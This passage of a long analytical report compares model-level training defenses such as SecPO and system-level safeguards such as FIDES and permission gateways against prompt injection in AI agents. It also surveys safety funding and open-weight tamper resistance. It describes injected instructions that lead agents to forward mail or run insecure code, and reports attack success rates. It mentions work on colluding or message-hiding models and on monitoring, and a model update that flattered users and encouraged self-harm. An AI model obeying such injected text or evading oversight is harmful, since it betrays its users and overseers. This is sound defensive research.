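In early 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November, offered roughly $40 million for technical AI safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas, with stars on eight that the foundation was especially eager to fund and daggers on three where proposals would face a high bar. Applicants could propose other topics, but the listed ones had priority. The first step was a 300-word expression of interest, so researchers could easily reshape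 a loosely related project to fit a starred topic.

Evaluators' backgrounds also affect what gets funded. Open Philanthropy said its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and wasn't meant to rank research by importance. An evaluator who has worked on interpretability can quickly recognize a good interpretability proposal, but may need outside advice on information-flow control. One person's background probably has more influence now that the foundation has sped up its decisions. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

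The UK AI Security Institute launched another large fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute asks for original proposals that "go beyond incremental improvements to existing work" and has applicants list their five most relevant research outputs. A team that wanted to apply familiar permissions to a new kind of agent could have the same trouble here as at a machine learning conference. But the institute also scores proposals on whether people could use the results in practice, which should help that team.

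Short grants might favor work that a small team can finish on a public model, and they probably discourage long studies of real products more than they discourage work on permissions. Open Philanthropy expected a single project to take six months to two years. That is enough time to retrain and test an open-weight model, and a team could test a permission scheme in AgentDojo about as quickly.

### Sorting 32 research areas

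An area in these two calls is model-level if its description mainly covers ways to change a model's design, training or weights, and system-level if it mainly covers ways to constrain, monitor or check a model without changing it. Tests and theories count with the kind of measure they examine, and "both" means that the description clearly covers each kind. The last column holds general research on how models behave and areas too broad to place. The funders didn't sort the areas this way.

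| Call | Areas | Model-level | System-level | Both | Neither or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | 21 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Open Philanthropy's five model-level areas are unlearning, alternatives to adversarial training, stress tests of alignment methods, training models to do more of their reasoning in words, and more transparent model designs. One of its two system-level areas is testing schemes for constraining and monitoring AIs that might work together against their operators. The other is using probes, small detectors that read a model's internal signals, to catch harmful actions. The two areas that count as both are applications of interpretability and research on models that hide messages in their written reasoning.

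UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* divides its topics mostly by academic discipline, which makes them harder to sort. Computational complexity counts as model-level because the institute wants mathematical guarantees for training methods in which people or weaker AIs supervise a stronger AI. Learning theory is less clear-cut. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* describes turning the factors that shape learning into "levers of control", so it counts as model-level, but Open Philanthropy's similar topic covers only why models generalize as they do, so it counts as "neither".

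Together, the two calls list nine model-level areas and three system-level ones. That is close to the 3.6 to 1 ratio among conference papers, but the match may well be luck. If learning theory and the stress tests moved to the last column, the count would be seven to three. The areas also don't come with budgets, so one could receive twenty times as much money as another.

Counting the Alignment Project's research areas can be a misleading way to judge what it funds. AI control is only one of the 11 areas, but a cryptographer or a game theorist could also apply with a project on control. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists two goals for the fund: to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt to, and to design systems that don't attempt them. The first is mostly about system-level safeguards and the second is mostly about the model, so the fund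 is evenly split by goals.

Neither list has a separate area for permissions or information-flow control. A permission scheme might qualify as AI control, which the institute says includes limits on what an AI can do, but applicants would have to make that connection themselves.

Open Philanthropy had a technical reason for its choices. It worried mainly that an AI might develop goals that conflict with those of its developers and users, and it wanted safety methods that would still work on systems far more capable than people. It thought monitoring could fail once AIs could cooperate undetected, or could reliably tell a test from a real chance to misbehave. It had a similar worry about training, since a very capable AI could deceive the people who rate its answers. These concerns are a reason to understand models better before relying on monitoring or training, which fits the large number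 of areas in the last column. They are less relevant to an email assistant that a stranger has tricked, but the call wasn't mainly about that problem.

### Government programs for security

Some government programs pay for research that would not appear in a search for AI safety. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has a long-running program on secure and trustworthy computing, whose priorities are reconsidered about once a decade. *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0* (McDaniel and Koushanfar, 2023) sets out a vision for the next ten years of that research, based partly on a workshop with 87 participants, 66 of them from universities and research centers.

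Only six of the 40 research topics in the vision statement are in its group on AI, and one of those six concerns using AI to improve security. Another seven are about the security of computer systems, including operating systems, hardware and security policy. One of the statement's main themes is the need to rebuild hardware and systems around stronger guarantees, such as better isolation between programs. Better isolation would also help contain a misled AI agent, even if the researcher who developed the isolation method had never thought about agents.

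McDaniel and Koushanfar's examples of generative AI risks are mostly about deepfakes, plagiarism, privacy and bias. None is about limiting an agent's tools, though few people used such agents in July 2023. Their statement is only advice to the NSF, so it doesn't show how the foundation divides its money.

Other public programs differ a lot in whether they focus on the model or the whole system. DARPA's GARD program, which grew out of research on adversarial examples, aimed to make machine learning models harder to deceive, and its defenses mostly concerned the model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up Safeguarded AI around a "gatekeeper", which would check another AI's proposed actions against a mathematical description of the world and a written safety requirement. The gatekeeper would be a system-level safeguard, much like a reference monitor. The NSF has also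 had a program on safe learning-enabled systems, which covers whole systems with learned parts.

AISI has funded work even further from the model. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, to protect critical infrastructure and social systems, such as healthcare and financial markets, as AI spreads through them. The first round of the larger fund is worth over £27 million and supports more than 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

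### What experts in Singapore recommended

In May 2026 more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on what AI safety researchers should study. They came from AI companies, universities, government institutes and civil society. The resulting *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives system-level work more prominence than either call does.

Its priorities for AI agents include confining them to closed environments, monitoring them while they work, identifying them so that people can trace their actions, and defending them against prompt injection. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents' risks, starting with least privilege. For open-weight models, the priorities shift towards filtering the training data and finding unlearning methods that retraining can't easily undo.

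The experts recommend changing the model where the developer can't control the surrounding software, and more outside controls where the developer can. This is roughly what one would expect if evidence guided the choice between model-level fixes and system-level safeguards. But writing a list of recommendations takes little effort, and the same people might choose differently when they need a paper or a grant.

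Bengio and colleagues also report that audits of system and organizational safety are uncommon. Such an audit would examine whether a system still works safely when a person makes a mistake, an employee acts maliciously or one component fails. It would also cover the company's procedures, such as who hears about a dangerous test result and whether anyone has to act on it. The report doesn't count audits, so this finding is based on the contributors' knowledge of the field. Companies may also know how to conduct an audit but not want one, so a shortage of audits doesn't necessarily mean a shortage of research.

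Bengio and colleagues similarly think that existing safety methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. If so, a larger research budget for permissions might help less than a customer or regulator who insists on them.

The consensus isn't entirely independent of the funders. Its contributors include Jaan Tallinn, who finances another large AI safety fund, and staff from AISI. They also include people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft. When a funder's priorities resemble the experts', it may be because the same people helped write both.

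### Where the money went

The amounts have grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it gave $157 million for technical AI safety in 2025 through over 200 grants, up from $46 million the year before. It attributes the increase partly to that year's call. A broader total that also includes security and efforts to bring more people into the field rose from $168 million to $351 million. In August 2026 alone, the foundation committed $352 million in that broader category, and it expected to pass $1 billion for the year.

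Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that it gave more than 70% of the 2025 total from 11 funders. Many of the bulletin's figures are guesses, and some money may be counted twice because the funders also give to each other. Still, if the foundation overlooks an area, other donors probably can't make up for it.

Some of its largest grants fund work other than model-level fixes. The biggest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organization for alignment research. Redwood Research, which helped establish the field of AI control, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Redwood also studies models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, so not all of its money is for system-level safeguards, but the grant shows that the funder isn't determined to avoid them. Another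 $68 million over three years goes to Epoch AI, which mainly tracks AI progress, work that is neither model-level nor system-level.

Coefficient Giving lists many of its grants publicly, so someone could sort them by the same rule as the research areas and add up the money in each group. The totals would be much better evidence than the topics in a call for proposals, because a funder can name a topic and then reject every proposal on it or receive none.

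### Do researchers follow funders?

The two large funding calls came too late to explain the preference for model-level fixes in the papers Silva counted, which run only through 2025. Open Philanthropy's call closed in April of that year, and the Alignment Project didn't plan to choose its projects until November. Experiments and peer review take months, so hardly any of those papers can have come from either program. Open Philanthropy has supported AI safety research since 2015, so earlier grants may have played a part, but it spent far less then.

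Funders also take many of their ideas from researchers. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a description of a training placement at the foundation, says writing part of a call usually involves a long literature review and consulting many outsiders. Topics that already interest researchers are therefore likely to appear in the next call. AISI says some parts of its agenda are more detailed than others largely because its own teams and collaborators had worked on them.

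A lack of applicants can also limit what a funder supports. In late 2025 the head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance team complained, in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, that funders received no promising applications for most of the work they wanted. The examples included two system-level safeguards: tools to detect dangerous AI behavior in real-world use, and router software to help companies stop thieves from copying a model's weights. This suggests that at least some money was available for system-level work and that too few people asked for it. But the foundation's main technical call that year hadn't listed either project, so researchers who chose their topics from that list had little reason to propose them.

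Some funders do try to change what people work on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) told users of the proof-checking language Lean that the Alignment Project aimed to bring more theorists and software verification experts into safety research, including people new to the subject. Irving now leads Resolution, so the people who set research priorities are not clearly separate from those who receive grants. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

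Those applications could show whether the money changed anyone's research. The 41 shortlisted teams that received nothing probably resemble the 60 winners more closely than researchers in general do. If the winners moved into the institute's areas over the next few years and the others didn't, that would be decent evidence that funding redirects research. If both groups published much the same work, the fund would mostly have paid people for what they already planned to do. The sample would be small, and some of the 41 may have found funding elsewhere. The comparison also couldn't show how many people wrote a proposal about training because they thought one about permissions would fail.

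Even a complete record of grants would omit company spending, which is probably the largest share of funding and is mostly unpublished. Anthropic's temporary reassignment of about 150 product engineers in 2026 gives a rough idea of the scale. If each engineer cost the company $500,000 a year, three months of their time would cost almost $19 million, nearly half of what Open Philanthropy set aside for its entire 2025 call. Companies also contribute to public funds. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Each backer may score applications by its own criteria, so some academic research also depends on what AI companies think is worth studying.

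## The two approaches compared on prompt injection

Prompt injection is the best problem for comparing the two approaches, because researchers have built both model-level fixes and system-level safeguards for it and tested many of them in AgentDojo, the simulated office with working tools. Both have improved a lot since 2024. Training can now stop most attacks by a persistent automated attacker, with little apparent downside for users. Rules outside the model can stop certain harmful actions however clever the attack is, but they also prevent the agent from completing some tasks or require the user to approve more actions.

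### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

A model can ignore a stranger's instructions only if something marks which text came from the stranger. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) divides the model's input into an instruction part, which the system's designer writes, and a data part, which could contain anything. It plants unrelated instructions in the data part of ordinary training examples. In one example, the instruction is to write a Python function, and the data specifies that the function should check whether a number is prime. The planted text is a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The secure answer is the function, and the insecure answer is about dinosaurs.

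Earlier training methods only rewarded the secure answer. This is enough for an image classifier with a few possible labels, because making "cat" more likely makes the other labels less likely. A language model can give so many answers that raising the probability of one may barely affect another. Chen and colleagues therefore used preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers and makes one more likely relative to the other. The researchers didn't have to label the pairs by hand because they knew which instruction they had planted.

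The model was trained on only two simple kinds of attack and tested on several others. Handwritten attacks never succeeded. In most cases, attacks optimized by computer against the model succeeded less than 10% of the time, under a quarter of the rate for the best earlier defense. The model stayed about as useful as before.

An improved version, Meta-SecAlign, also had single-digit attack success rates in its original tests, but newer adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 95% of the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported that most of twelve published defenses failed under adaptive testing.

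### The idea behind SecPO

Two years after SecAlign, *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) blamed Meta-SecAlign's failure on training only against weak, fixed attacks and on a training objective that kept the model too close to the original.

Preference optimization normally penalizes a model for diverging far from its original behavior, so that training doesn't damage its other abilities. But the original model follows injected instructions, so on an attacked input the penalty favors the behavior its developers want to remove.

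Chen and colleagues imagine an ideal model that would answer clean inputs exactly as the original model does and ignore any attack added to them. Its answer to an attacked input would therefore be the original model's answer to the clean version. The developers made each attacked input by adding an attack to a clean one, so they can run the original model on the clean version and use its answer as the target.

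Let x be the clean input, x′ the same input with an attack in it, g the good answer to the user's request, and b the bad answer, which follows the attacker's instruction. Let π₀(g | x) be the probability that the original model gives answer g to input x, and let π be the model in training. SecPO minimizes

L = −log σ( β log [π(g | x′) / π₀(g | x)] − β log [π(b | x′) / π₀(b | x)] ).

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The parameter β, which the team set to 0.1, controls how close training keeps the new model to its target. The loss falls as the new model shifts probability from b to g. Meta-SecAlign's loss is the same except that it uses π₀(g | x′) and π₀(b | x′), the original model's probabilities on the attacked input.

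For example, suppose the original model is 100 times as likely to give the good answer as the bad one on the clean input, and the attack reverses these odds. Partway through training, the new model is equally likely to give either answer when attacked. This is already a hundredfold improvement on the original model under attack, which is Meta-SecAlign's baseline, so its loss pushes less hard for further improvement. SecPO's baseline is the original model on the clean input, and the new model still falls short of that by a factor of 100. With β at 0.1, SecPO therefore pushes about 1.6 times as hard as Meta-SecAlign on this example. The two losses push equally hard when an attack doesn't shift the original model's preference at all, so SecPO puts relatively more weight on the attacks that work.

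Chen and colleagues also prove that minimizing this loss gives the same result as rewarding secure answers while keeping the model close to the ideal one. The proof assumes unlimited data and model capacity, and a standard model of preferences that their training pairs may not satisfy. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the method works.

The other change is adversarial training on much stronger attacks. For each of 19,157 training examples, an automated search made 240 attempts to mislead the current version of the model, and the team trained the model on the most effective one. Training a model with 8 billion parameters this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end chips. The team reused the attacks to train a larger open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, in seven hours on eight chips.

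On a test of simple instruction-following, one kind of adaptive attack succeeded 93.7% of the time against Qwen3.6-27B trained with Meta-SecAlign's method. Using stronger attacks in training reduced this to 60.9%, and adding the new loss reduced it further to 13.3%.

### Results with 800 attempts per task

The table compares the original Qwen3.6-27B with versions trained by the Meta-SecAlign and SecPO methods. DTaP and AgentDyn are two newer tests for agents.

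| Test | Original | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AgentDojo, standard attack | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, AgentDojo, up to 800 adaptive attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Attack success, DTaP, fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| Tasks completed without attack, AgentDojo | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| Tasks completed without attack, AgentDyn | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |

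Meta-SecAlign looked like a near-complete solution against the standard attack, but it was hardly better than no defense against an attacker with 800 attempts per task. SecPO reduced the share of tasks in which any of those attempts succeeded to 8.8%.

The 8.8% comes from seven successful attacks in 80 test cases, each pairing a user request with an attacker's goal. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.6% to 17.2%. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a far larger model with several defenses of its own, succeeded in nine of the 80 cases, too small a difference to show which is more resistant. None of the cases came from AgentDojo's simulated bank.

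Chen and colleagues report no noticeable loss of usefulness. On six benchmarks of science, mathematics and instruction-following, the average score was 89.1%, compared with 88.9% for the original model. The evidence from agent tasks is weaker because AgentDyn has only 60 ordinary tasks and could easily miss a loss of several percentage points.

Some other secure models do seem to lose usefulness. Only 2.2% of the DTaP attacks worked against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0, but it completed 70.0% of the AgentDyn tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues examined the failures and found that unnecessary refusals explained much of the gap.

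### What 88 successes in 1,000 would mean

Suppose a bank's assistant pays customers' bills, and criminals target 1,000 payments of $2,000 each. At an 8.8% success rate, they would divert 88 payments and steal $176,000. That is far less than the roughly $1.6 million they would steal if the assistant used a model with Meta-SecAlign's training, but few banks would accept a security measure that normally allowed losses that large.

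The attacks are also cheap. In the AgentDojo test, a successful attack on the SecPO model cost an average of $34.90, up from $5.92 for Meta-SecAlign. This sixfold increase may deter spammers but won't deter someone stealing $2,000. A bank could tolerate 88 successes in 1,000 if attacks were very rare, as banks tolerate some card fraud, but criminals decide how often to attack and which accounts to target. The bank would therefore need another safeguard, such as a limit on payments to new recipients. The test didn't include banking tasks, so the real success rate against a bank could be quite different.

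The same 8.8% attack success rate might be good enough for a search assistant that only reads web pages and writes answers. If one search in 1,000 runs into a planted instruction, that rate means 88 bad answers per million searches. Those answers would recommend an attacker's shop or repeat a false claim. Some could do real harm, especially on medical questions, but the assistant can't move money, and the user can check another source.

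The attacks that still worked often presented an extra action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a user asked a coding agent to repair a software setup. The attacker had placed a claim in a project file that the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran some unrelated, insecure code. The agent made the repair and also wrote and ran the code. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not notice the attack.

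SecPO also solves a narrower problem than the one an email assistant faces. It relies on the surrounding software to mark which text is untrusted and trains the model to ignore any instructions in that text. But an assistant sometimes needs to follow an instruction in an email, such as the accountant's request for last year's invoices, if the user's own request covers it. Chen and colleagues say that nobody can yet train a model to do this reliably.

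### Six ways to build a safer agent

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assume someone will eventually fool the model. They think training and attack detection make this harder but can't rule it out, and that a general-purpose agent is unlikely to be reliably secure with current language models. They therefore propose restricting what agents can do, so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

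"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" describes six design patterns. In the strictest, the action selector, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results. For example, a customer service chatbot built this way could only link to a customer's last order or point to the password settings.

Plan-then-execute is more flexible. The model commits to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third action or change the address, though it can change the email's contents.

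The map-reduce pattern uses a separate model call for each document and accepts only a restricted answer. If the task is to find this month's invoices, for instance, each call answers yes or no. A malicious file can cause its own call to answer yes wrongly, but it can't affect how the system treats the other files.

In the dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed, one model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools. Code-then-execute extends this by having the planning model write a complete program, which then runs on the untrusted data. The sixth pattern, context minimization, deals with manipulative users. If a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount, the system can turn the request into a database search and delete the customer's words before the model writes its reply.

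Beurer-Kellner's team examined ten applications. For an email and calendar assistant, they recommend plan-then-execute, the dual-model pattern or code-then-execute. All three let the assistant send mail but leave an attacker some influence over the mail's contents.

### How FIDES blocks an action

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that adds labels to the dual-model pattern. One label records whether data is trusted, and another records who may read it. When the system combines data from several sources, the result is untrusted if any source is, and only people who may read every source may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a text based on both.

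The simplest version of these rules doesn't use a second model. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

1. The user's request enters the model's input with the label "trusted".
2. The model requests the emails. Reading mail has no harmful side effects, so the software allows it.
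3. The mail program returns the messages. The software labels their text "untrusted", and since that text is now part of the model's input, the whole input becomes untrusted.
4. The attack works, and the model produces a request to send the top message to the attacker. This request inherits the "untrusted" label.
5. Before sending anything, the software checks the rule for outgoing mail, which requires a trusted request. It refuses to send the message and returns an error to the agent.

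The software never had to recognize the attack, so rewording the attack wouldn't help. But the rule would also block the summary email the user wanted, because the model would request it after reading the same untrusted text.

FIDES gets around this by storing the text of the emails in variables and giving the planning model only the variables' names. The planning model calls a second model, which has no tools, to summarize the emails and store the summary in another variable. The planning model then issues a command to send that variable's contents to the manager, which the software allows because the planning model has processed only trusted text. The attacker can still corrupt the summary, perhaps with false bank details, but can't change who receives it.

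This method fails when the next action depends on what the email says, for example when the user wants a calendar entry added only if someone has asked for a meeting. FIDES can then restrict the second model to a yes-or-no answer and show that answer to the planning model. An attacker could still cause an unwanted calendar entry, but could hardly fit a new instruction into a yes or no. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their main experiments because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it.

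### Tasks lost and approvals saved

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the model, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with the rules on. They had inspected the apparent successes by hand and excluded some, including attacks that changed a piece of text without changing the agent's actions. The zero means no attack broke the rules, but some users could still have received a misleading summary.

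The next table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In banking, where a firm guarantee matters most, FIDES completed little more than half as many tasks as an ordinary agent. Many of its failures were by design, because users often ask the banking agent to read a file and do what it says, such as scheduling a payment, and the rules forbid this if the file is untrusted.

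Costa and colleagues also labeled data cautiously. If any AgentDojo attack used the text of an email, they labeled the text of every email as untrusted. A company that could verify bills from its regular suppliers might lose fewer tasks. Other failures came from GPT-4o mishandling the variables. Switching to a better model, OpenAI's o1, raised the share of travel tasks that FIDES completed from 41% to 68%.

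When an action is blocked, the software can ask a person to approve it instead of abandoning the task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that many commercial agents already ask for approval before any consequential action. Information-flow control can reduce these requests, because the software needs to ask only about actions that break a rule.

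In tests on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked about every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. Adding simple labels and rules reduced this to 32, and FIDES reduced it to 19, with about the same share of tasks completed. When no approvals were allowed, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of the tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%.

Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planning model the rules so that the model can account for them in its plans. Prudentia completed 59.1% of the tasks without asking a person for approval. It can also ask a person to vouch for a whole email instead of approving each action. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, one approval can replace ten. But a person who vouches for an email without noticing a hidden instruction also approves the attack, so each remaining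 approval matters more.

The results depend on people reading the remaining requests and rejecting harmful actions. If the company's agent currently acts without asking anyone, these rules would add interruptions rather than reduce them.

### Cheaper, simpler rules

Some safeguards don't need labels on all the data. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) tests a gateway that checks each action before it happens. The agent can send something only to a destination that the user named or that appears in the organization's directory. It can delete or cancel something only if the user's request contains a matching word. On AgentDojo, the gateway blocked 88.9% of the attackers' goals that involved changing or sending something, and left 91 of the 97 user tasks unaffected. The test replayed recorded actions instead of running a live model, so it doesn't show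 what an agent would do after a refusal.

The software in Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* (2026) remembers what an agent has done and blocks forbidden combinations of actions. An agent may have good reasons to read confidential documents and to send external mail, for example, but doing both in one session could leak the documents. To test the rules without relying on the model to resist, Muruaga inserted the attackers' actions directly into AgentDojo sessions. The rules cut the success rate of data theft from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting, to zero, but 4.0% of destructive actions and 12.1% of manipulations still got through. Task completion fell by 8.6 percentage points in one configuration and 13.9 in another.

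An even simpler check can work when developers know exactly what they need to protect. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on an automated attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defenses. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that didn't fail was ordinary code that checked each answer before the user received it, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But the researchers had planted the secrets themselves, and it is much harder to write a check for every sensitive fact in someone's mailbox.

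### When every label becomes secret

Information-flow control has an old problem called label creep, in which labels build up until an agent, like the email assistant, can hardly send anything. In a team of agents, a "secret" label also spreads from one agent to the next.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) examined whether a better arrangement of agents could prevent this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They simulated teams of 5 to 20 agents on tasks that mostly involved 20 connected actions, and measured the share of actions that ended up with a secret label.

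Direct connections helped most, because messages didn't have to pass through other agents and spread the label to them. Across nine arrangements, label creep tended to fall as the share of possible connections present rose, with a correlation as strong as −0.96. Having more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them also helped. But direct connections take a lot of work to monitor. A fully connected team of 5 agents has 10 connections, while a team of 20 has 190.

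Even the best arrangement couldn't prevent labels from spreading. Gregory and colleagues conclude that these systems also need a safe way to remove labels. FIDES's yes-or-no answers and Prudentia's approvals are early attempts to do this for trust labels. The simulation didn't use a language model, and it counted labeled actions rather than failed tasks, so its results can't show how much work a real company would lose. They do suggest that the problem gets worse as tasks get longer, and companies are giving agents longer tasks.

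### Two kinds of guarantee

SecPO's protection is statistical. It stopped most of the attacks in several tests, but Chen and colleagues accept that a stronger attack may defeat it. FIDES guarantees that no untrusted text can cause a forbidden action, provided that the labels are right, the rules cover every dangerous action and the software has no flaws. These conditions are hard to meet. Chen and colleagues point to several sandboxes that failed in 2026 although people had believed them secure, and argue that their results weaken the claim that nobody can rely on a model for security.

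Putting a safeguard outside the model doesn't by itself guarantee that attacks will fail. Chen and colleagues collected results for six add-ons to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly filters and detectors. Adaptive attacks succeeded 83% to 99% of the time with the add-ons and 100% without them. These add-ons are system-level safeguards, but most of them depend on a model to recognize an attack, and they did far worse than SecPO's training. A learned filter may have no advantage over training, unlike a fixed rule about who may receive a file.

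The headline results for SecPO and FIDES aren't directly comparable. Chen's team allowed 800 adaptive attempts per task, while Costa and colleagues used one standard attack and an older model. A standard attack is a fairer test of fixed rules than of a trained defense, but it doesn't test whether a determined attacker would find a harmful action that the rules allow.

The two approaches could work well together. If attacks got past SecPO's training 8.8% of the time and past Ali and colleagues' gateway 11.1% of the time, and the failures were independent, about 1% would get past both. Attackers would probably do better by choosing goals that the gateway permits. A robust model could also help where FIDES has no protection, by making the summary itself harder to corrupt. Chen and colleagues say their model can work with any system-level safeguard, but in their AgentDojo tests they combined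 it only with a repetition of the user's request.

### Security researchers on both sides

Several of the leading model-level defenses came from security researchers, so disciplinary background alone does not determine which approach people choose. SecAlign appeared at CCS and its predecessor, StruQ, at USENIX Security, both security conferences. David Wagner, the Berkeley security researcher who helped establish the narrow problem of altered images, co-wrote both papers and SecPO. He has also worked on a filter that removes planted instructions and on a design that separates agents by their privileges.

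Other researchers have also worked on both sides. Chawin Sitawarin helped break the twelve defenses and then worked on SecPO. Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr helped build AgentDojo, which they published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and later worked on the design patterns.

For prompt injection, the difference in how much each approach limits users seems to explain the preference for model-level fixes better than a difference in training does. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant can add SecPO's training without obviously taking anything away from its users, while a strict rule might stop the assistant from paying a bill that arrived by email. The company would have a practical reason to try the model-level fix first even if conferences and funders had no preference.

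## Technical reasons to change the model

System-level safeguards suit the email assistant well because its owner controls the surrounding software and the attacker controls only some of the text the assistant reads. Many other safety problems are harder to handle this way, and for some of them, changing the model may be the best or only option.

### Nothing outside the weights survives a download

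A developer that releases an open-weight model can include a filter for dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the model can switch the filter off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer also can't monitor the copies or take them back. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company restored an earlier one. It couldn't have done the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

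Some kinds of misuse are already common. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. People have also retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

This argument for model-level fixes applies when the person running the model wants to do harm. A company that downloads a model to build an email assistant has good reason to keep its permission checks, and instructions hidden in an email can't remove them. The argument therefore barely applies to prompt injection, even for open-weight models.

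A developer can also use split deployment, in which users run some of the model's layers and the developer keeps the rest on a server. The two parts must communicate for every token, which makes the model slow, and nobody knows how hard it would be for attackers to reconstruct the missing layers. Casper and colleagues treat split deployment as a possible step toward a full release. After a full release, the only protections left are those built into the weights, and these may be weak.

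### Safeguards that more training removes

Further training can undo any model's safeguards given enough data and time, so researchers mostly try to increase how much of each is needed. They measure resistance in training steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights once after a small batch of examples. Researchers who develop a safeguard often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps. Casper and colleagues found that the best safeguards last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

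In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared models and safeguards under the same attacks. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. They attacked each model in nine ways, mostly by training it on harmful examples, and tried 40 settings per attack to find the most damaging one. A score from 0 to 1 measured how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge, because a model that can't answer ordinary questions is of little use to a criminal.

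All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88 without extra protection and 0.87 with a defense called CRL. Another defense, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the protected model's accuracy on the knowledge test was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the original. A few tests on larger models suggested that size doesn't help. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples.

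Some defenses did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. One of them cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defense might help a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, where a customer could slip in a few harmful examples, but someone who has the weights has no reason to stop at 64 steps.

All the defenses that Hossain and colleagues tested try to make a model refuse, which leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights.

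### Models that never learned

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data has given the most durable protection so far. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats.

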